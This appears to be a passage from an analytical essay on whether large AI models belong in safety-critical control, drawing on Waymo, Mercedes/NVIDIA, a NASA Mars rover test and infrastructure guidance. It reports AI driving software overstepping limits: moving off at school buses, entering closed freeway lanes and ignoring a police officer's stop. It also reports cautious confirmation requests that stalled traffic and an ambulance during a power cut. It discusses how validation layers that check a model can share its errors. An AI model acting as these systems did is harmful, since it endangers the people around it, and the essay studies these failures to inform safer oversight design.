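MCAS and the panda board apply fixed rules to a few numbers, and neither can recognise a situation its designers left out. Developers keep a large model in the loop because they hope it will cope with such situations. They have a good argument in driving, because there are so many rare situations on the road.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. The car would then meet an odd situation every 1,000 miles on average, even though no single kind seems worth much effort. In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were driving about two million miles a week. A fleet driving that far would meet 2,000 odd situations a week, but any particular kind only once in five weeks. Rules for 1,000 of the kinds would cover a tenth of the encounters. A general model that could handle half of all the situations it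 had never seen would cover five times as many. Real situations aren't equally common, so rules for the 1,000 most common kinds would cover more than a tenth, but many kinds would still have no rule.

### Waymo's fast and slow models

Waymo's own account of its design appears in two posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

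Waymo adapts one large model into three teachers. One drives, one simulates traffic and one looks for faults in recorded driving. The driving teacher is too big to make decisions in a car in real time, so Waymo distills it into a smaller student. The software in the car has the same general structure as the large model, which Waymo says helps the student learn more from its teacher.

That structure has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects and a more detailed internal description of the scene. The slow part is a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, that works from camera images. Another network uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car.

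Waymo's example of a rare scene is a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, so a system that looks only for free space could drive past the flames. The vision-language model can signal that the car should take another route or turn around. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space, so it uses them only for hints. If the fire is 200 m away and the car is travelling at 15 m/s, a hint that takes two seconds is still useful because the car has about 13 seconds to respond. The hint would come too late if a child stepped out 20 m ahead.

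A distilled student therefore does most of the driving, and the general model influences it. The posts give no figures for the size of either model, the time a hint takes or how often a hint changes the route. Waymo claims more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but this figure is for the whole service, so we can't tell from it how many crashes the general model prevented or whether the student could have done as well without it.

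### A validation layer that uses AI

In Waymo's cars, a separate program checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this program an independent validation layer and a "hard backstop". Waymo also says the program is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

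This makes the validation layer very different from the microcontroller on the panda board. An engineer can read the line of panda's code that compares a braking command with −3.5 m/s² and be sure of what it does. To judge whether a path risks a collision, the validation layer needs a prediction of where a cyclist will be in three seconds, which no short formula can give. The layer can catch many more kinds of mistake than panda can, but it needs much the same evidence as the model it checks.

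The validation layer may also not be independent of the driving model. According to the December post, the network that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them, and the main model's list of objects helps make validation possible. If the layer depends on that list, neither it nor the driving model will react to a pedestrian missing from the list.

Even a small overlap between the driving model's errors and the layer's matters a great deal at Waymo's scale. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 miles and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million miles, or about once a year for a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If 5% of the dangerous paths come from errors that both share, one gets through about every two million miles, or once a week.

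Waymo favours ever larger models but doesn't let them act without a check. Its rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi rely more heavily on end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. He said that even the best models with trillions of parameters hallucinate, and that a car can't start over after an error.

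### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation before the car crosses. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

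Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The Voice of San Francisco reported 1,593 stoppages, based on Waymo's data, and each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

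Some invented figures show how such a backlog can form. Suppose each of 1,000 cars reaches ten dark junctions an hour and asks staff for help at one in ten of them, which makes 1,000 requests an hour. A worker who needs 30 seconds for each can answer 120 an hour, so the company needs nine workers. With only five, the queue grows by 400 requests an hour. On a normal day with 20 requests an hour, one worker would be enough.

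Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution when its fleet was small. Each request was sensible for a single car, but hundreds of waiting cars could stop traffic. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car separately cannot work out that order.

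This incident is one of the best arguments for flexibility. Stopping to ask for help was supposed to be the cautious choice, but it held up an ambulance. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. The onboard software now has more freedom to act and relies less on the remote human check.

### School buses

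US drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but then drove on while children were still getting on or off. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software version released on 20 August, which had a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. An existing feature kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new predictions led the software to calculate that the car was in the school bus's way, so the car moved off.

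The fault came from combining a new prediction method with an old, unchanged rule. Neither was obviously wrong by itself, and a developer who retested only the predictions could easily have missed the fault.

The corrected software reached every car by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school, a restriction that requires no new software or understanding of buses.

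In January 2026, a car failed in Austin for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, but the car's software had been right to stop, and the human check made the outcome worse.

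According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Floods, roadworks and police officers

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. Each involved a condition any human driver would expect to encounter at some point.

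| Condition | Vehicles recalled | What the car did | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast road | 3,791 | Detected the water and slowed but didn't stop | Kept cars away from places and weather with a flood risk |
| Freeway roadworks, spring | 3,871 | Passed closure signs or drove between cones | Restricted freeway driving, then changed the software |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes again | Restricted freeway driving |
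| Officer directing traffic | 4,488 | Stopped, then moved off when traffic hid the officer | Changed the software |

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into deep floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the conditions in which its whole fleet could drive, according to its report to the regulator (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It was still working on a permanent correction when it filed the recall in May.

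Roadworks were harder. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases from April and May and gives two causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Every driverless car had new software by 29 June. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the November filings. Waymo narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

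Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries in these freeway cases.

The case with the police officer is directly relevant to vision-language models because Waymo's August post uses an officer's hand signals to explain why the company needs one. In May, a car correctly interpreted an officer's signal to stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had done the hard part, interpreting the gesture, but it lacked a simple memory that a stop signal applies until somebody cancels it.

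### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

In the Mercedes CLA, an end-to-end model does the core driving while a "classical" safety system runs in parallel. NVIDIA, which developed the system with Mercedes-Benz, says the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA calls the CLA's system Level 2++, so a driver still has to supervise it. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes the same pairing for a future driverless robotaxi.

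Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists another component, a "policy and safety evaluator". NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the CES trade show in January 2026 that the learned model drives when the evaluator determines with confidence that the model can handle the situation safely, and that the classical system takes over otherwise.

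A Simplex switch instead relies on a calculation that engineers can check. Confidence is an estimate, and it may be very high even when a model mistakes a white lorry for sky. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcements how the evaluator measures confidence, how often it hands over control or how often it is wrong.

Choosing by confidence can also send the hardest situations to the classical system, which is the less capable driver. In an invented example, the learned model would fail in 50 of 1,000 unfamiliar situations. The evaluator hands 200 of the 1,000 to the classical system, including 30 of the 50 in which the learned model would fail, so 20 of its failures remain. If the classical system has to drive through the 200 situations and fails in 20% of them, it adds 40 failures. The total rises to 60, so the car would have been safer without the switch. If the classical system only has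 to slow down and stop, and fails in 5% of them, it adds 10, and the total falls to 30. The benefit therefore depends as much on the classical system's task as on the evaluator.

The CLA had the best overall safety score of any car assessed in 2025 by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to the result. This score mostly reflects how the car protects people in a crash and how it reacts to standard emergencies, so it provides little evidence about choosing between two driving systems in an unusual situation.

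The large model also appears not to run in the car. Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA presents its Alpamayo models as teacher models, which carmakers can adapt, distill and test before they put anything in a vehicle. The learned half of the CLA's system would then be closer to Waymo's student model than to a general model driving the car.

### Planning a drive on Mars

NASA has avoided the time limit by using a general model to plan routes in advance. On 8 and 10 December 2025, its Perseverance rover followed routes on Mars that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. A radio signal takes about 12 minutes to travel the average distance to Mars, so nobody can steer the rover live. Human planners normally study images of the ground and choose waypoints, where the rover starts its next instructions.

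In this test, Claude analyzed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and wrote a route with waypoints. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, they made only small changes. At one narrow passage between sand ripples, they divided the route into finer steps because they had ground-level images that Claude lacked.

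The rover drove without Claude's involvement. It mapped the ground as it moved, compared possible paths from one waypoint to the next and chose one. If the plan had led towards a rock too small to see from orbit, the rover's conventional navigation software could have steered round it.

The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second. Two successful drives are very weak statistical evidence, because by the exact formula behind the rule of three they exclude only a failure rate above 78%. The case for safety therefore depends on the checks and the rover's own navigation. The benefit also differed from the one carmakers want. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect to halve their planning time, but the test didn't show that Claude copes with unfamiliar ground better than a human planner.

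Many industrial decisions allow time to review a general model's proposal before acting on it. For example, a plant operator can have the model propose tomorrow's temperature settings and then test them in a simulator overnight. There is no time for such a review when a vehicle is burning on the road.

### Large models in control loops

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle for models trained for one kind of machine. The general models in DrivingBench took 5 to 22 seconds per command, but none was built to drive. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that reasons in words before it plans a path. In a test car on the road, the model took 99 ms per answer, in which time a car moving at 30 m/s travels 3 m. In difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that didn't reason first. This comparison measures the value of reasoning but doesn't show how a much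 smaller network would have done.

In the *Gemini Robotics* report (Google DeepMind, 2025), a large model in a data centre controls a robot's arms through a smaller component on the robot. Each answer takes about 250 ms but contains a series of movements, so the robot still gets 50 commands a second. It therefore receives about a dozen commands before it can respond to anything new. That delay is fine when the robot is folding paper but dangerous if it is catching a falling knife. The robot also depends on its connection to the data centre, and the power cut in San Francisco disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

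*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compares a robot controller trained on many tasks with controllers that had each learned a single task. The people running the real-world trials didn't know which controller they were testing. After some extra training on the task in question, the broadly trained controller succeeded more often, coped better with changed conditions and needed a fraction of the data. Without that extra training, its results were mixed. Broad training helped most as preparation for a single task, which also supports using a large model before operation.

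Robot trials of this kind are too small to show whether a system fails rarely enough for safety-critical control. A developer who wants to keep a large model in the loop also has to show that it adds something a student model can't learn from it. Hegde and colleagues' planner kept at least part of the benefit when it ran without the language model that had helped to train it. None of these experiments measured how much of the benefit a student model loses.

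### Advice for power stations and water plants

Government agencies take a much stricter view of plants that supply power, water and other essential services. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical processes.

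The agencies advise that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. They accept other uses, such as predicting when a pump will need repair or helping staff to analyse data. They also want operators to keep humans responsible for safety, watch for drift and be able to continue without the AI if it fails. Where possible, operators should send data out to an AI system rather than give it permanent access to the control network.

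The guidance is advisory and rests more on judgement than on trials. It suits plants better than cars. Most plants already have working conventional controllers, and many can shut down safely, so an operator loses little by keeping a language model away from the safety functions. A robotaxi has no conventional system that drives equally well, and it can't always stop safely where it is.

Its reliance on human oversight also needs testing against experience. The remote worker in Michigan was the human in the loop and gave the wrong answer. In San Francisco, there were too few humans. Plant operators face the same danger if one person has to approve suggestions from many systems, especially in an emergency, when the suggestions all arrive at once.

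Zheng and colleagues also advise against giving general models direct control. They add that a learned component should output an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which its result is valid, and should return "unknown" when those conditions fail. Otherwise, the receiving software will use a guess as if it were a fact. This requirement would improve Waymo's hints as well as a plant's advice.

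### The two arguments against the record

The best argument for keeping a large model in the loop is that developers can't list every situation in advance and that stopping is sometimes dangerous. The power cut supports the claim about stopping. Waymo's recalls give less support to the claim about listing situations, because any developer would list school buses, floods, roadworks and police officers. In most of these cases, the car also recognised the condition. It stopped for the bus, detected the water and interpreted the officer's instructions correctly, but then gave the information too little weight or failed to retain it. The software failed to recognise the condition only in some of the roadworks cases.

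A short fixed rule might have helped the cars that had already interpreted the scene correctly, since better scene understanding would have done little for them. For example, a car that has stopped for a school bus must stay there until the lights go off and the stop arm folds in, whatever the rest of the software calculates. An engineer could test that rule completely, except for the perception it depends on. But if a bus breaks down with its arm extended, the car will wait behind it until someone intervenes, and a fleet with many such rules could block a city in the next emergency.

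The best argument against the large model is that nobody can state what it will do in conditions outside its tests, so each update may bring a new fault. The school-bus recall fits this argument well, but an update to one learned component caused that fault, and the same could happen with a small network. The roadworks cases are stronger evidence, because the cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of corrections and a narrowing of their operating region. The company and the regulator eventually took them off the freeway.

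Recalls are a biased sample, though. Waymo has to report the cars that drove into floodwater, but it files no report when a hint sends a car safely round a fire. Engineers could test the large model fairly by running it silently in a fleet that a small model drives and recording each situation in which the two disagree. They could then replay those situations in a simulator and count how often the large model's advice would have prevented or caused a crash.

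Whether the slow model's advice does more good than harm would depend on what the advice is allowed to change. Suppose the model raises a false alarm once in 10,000 miles and gives a vital warning once in a million. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would get 200 false alarms and two vital warnings. If an alarm only makes the car choose another street, 200 short detours are worth accepting to avoid two serious accidents. If it makes the car brake hard on a motorway, and one sudden stop in 50 causes a crash, the false alarms will cause four crashes a week.
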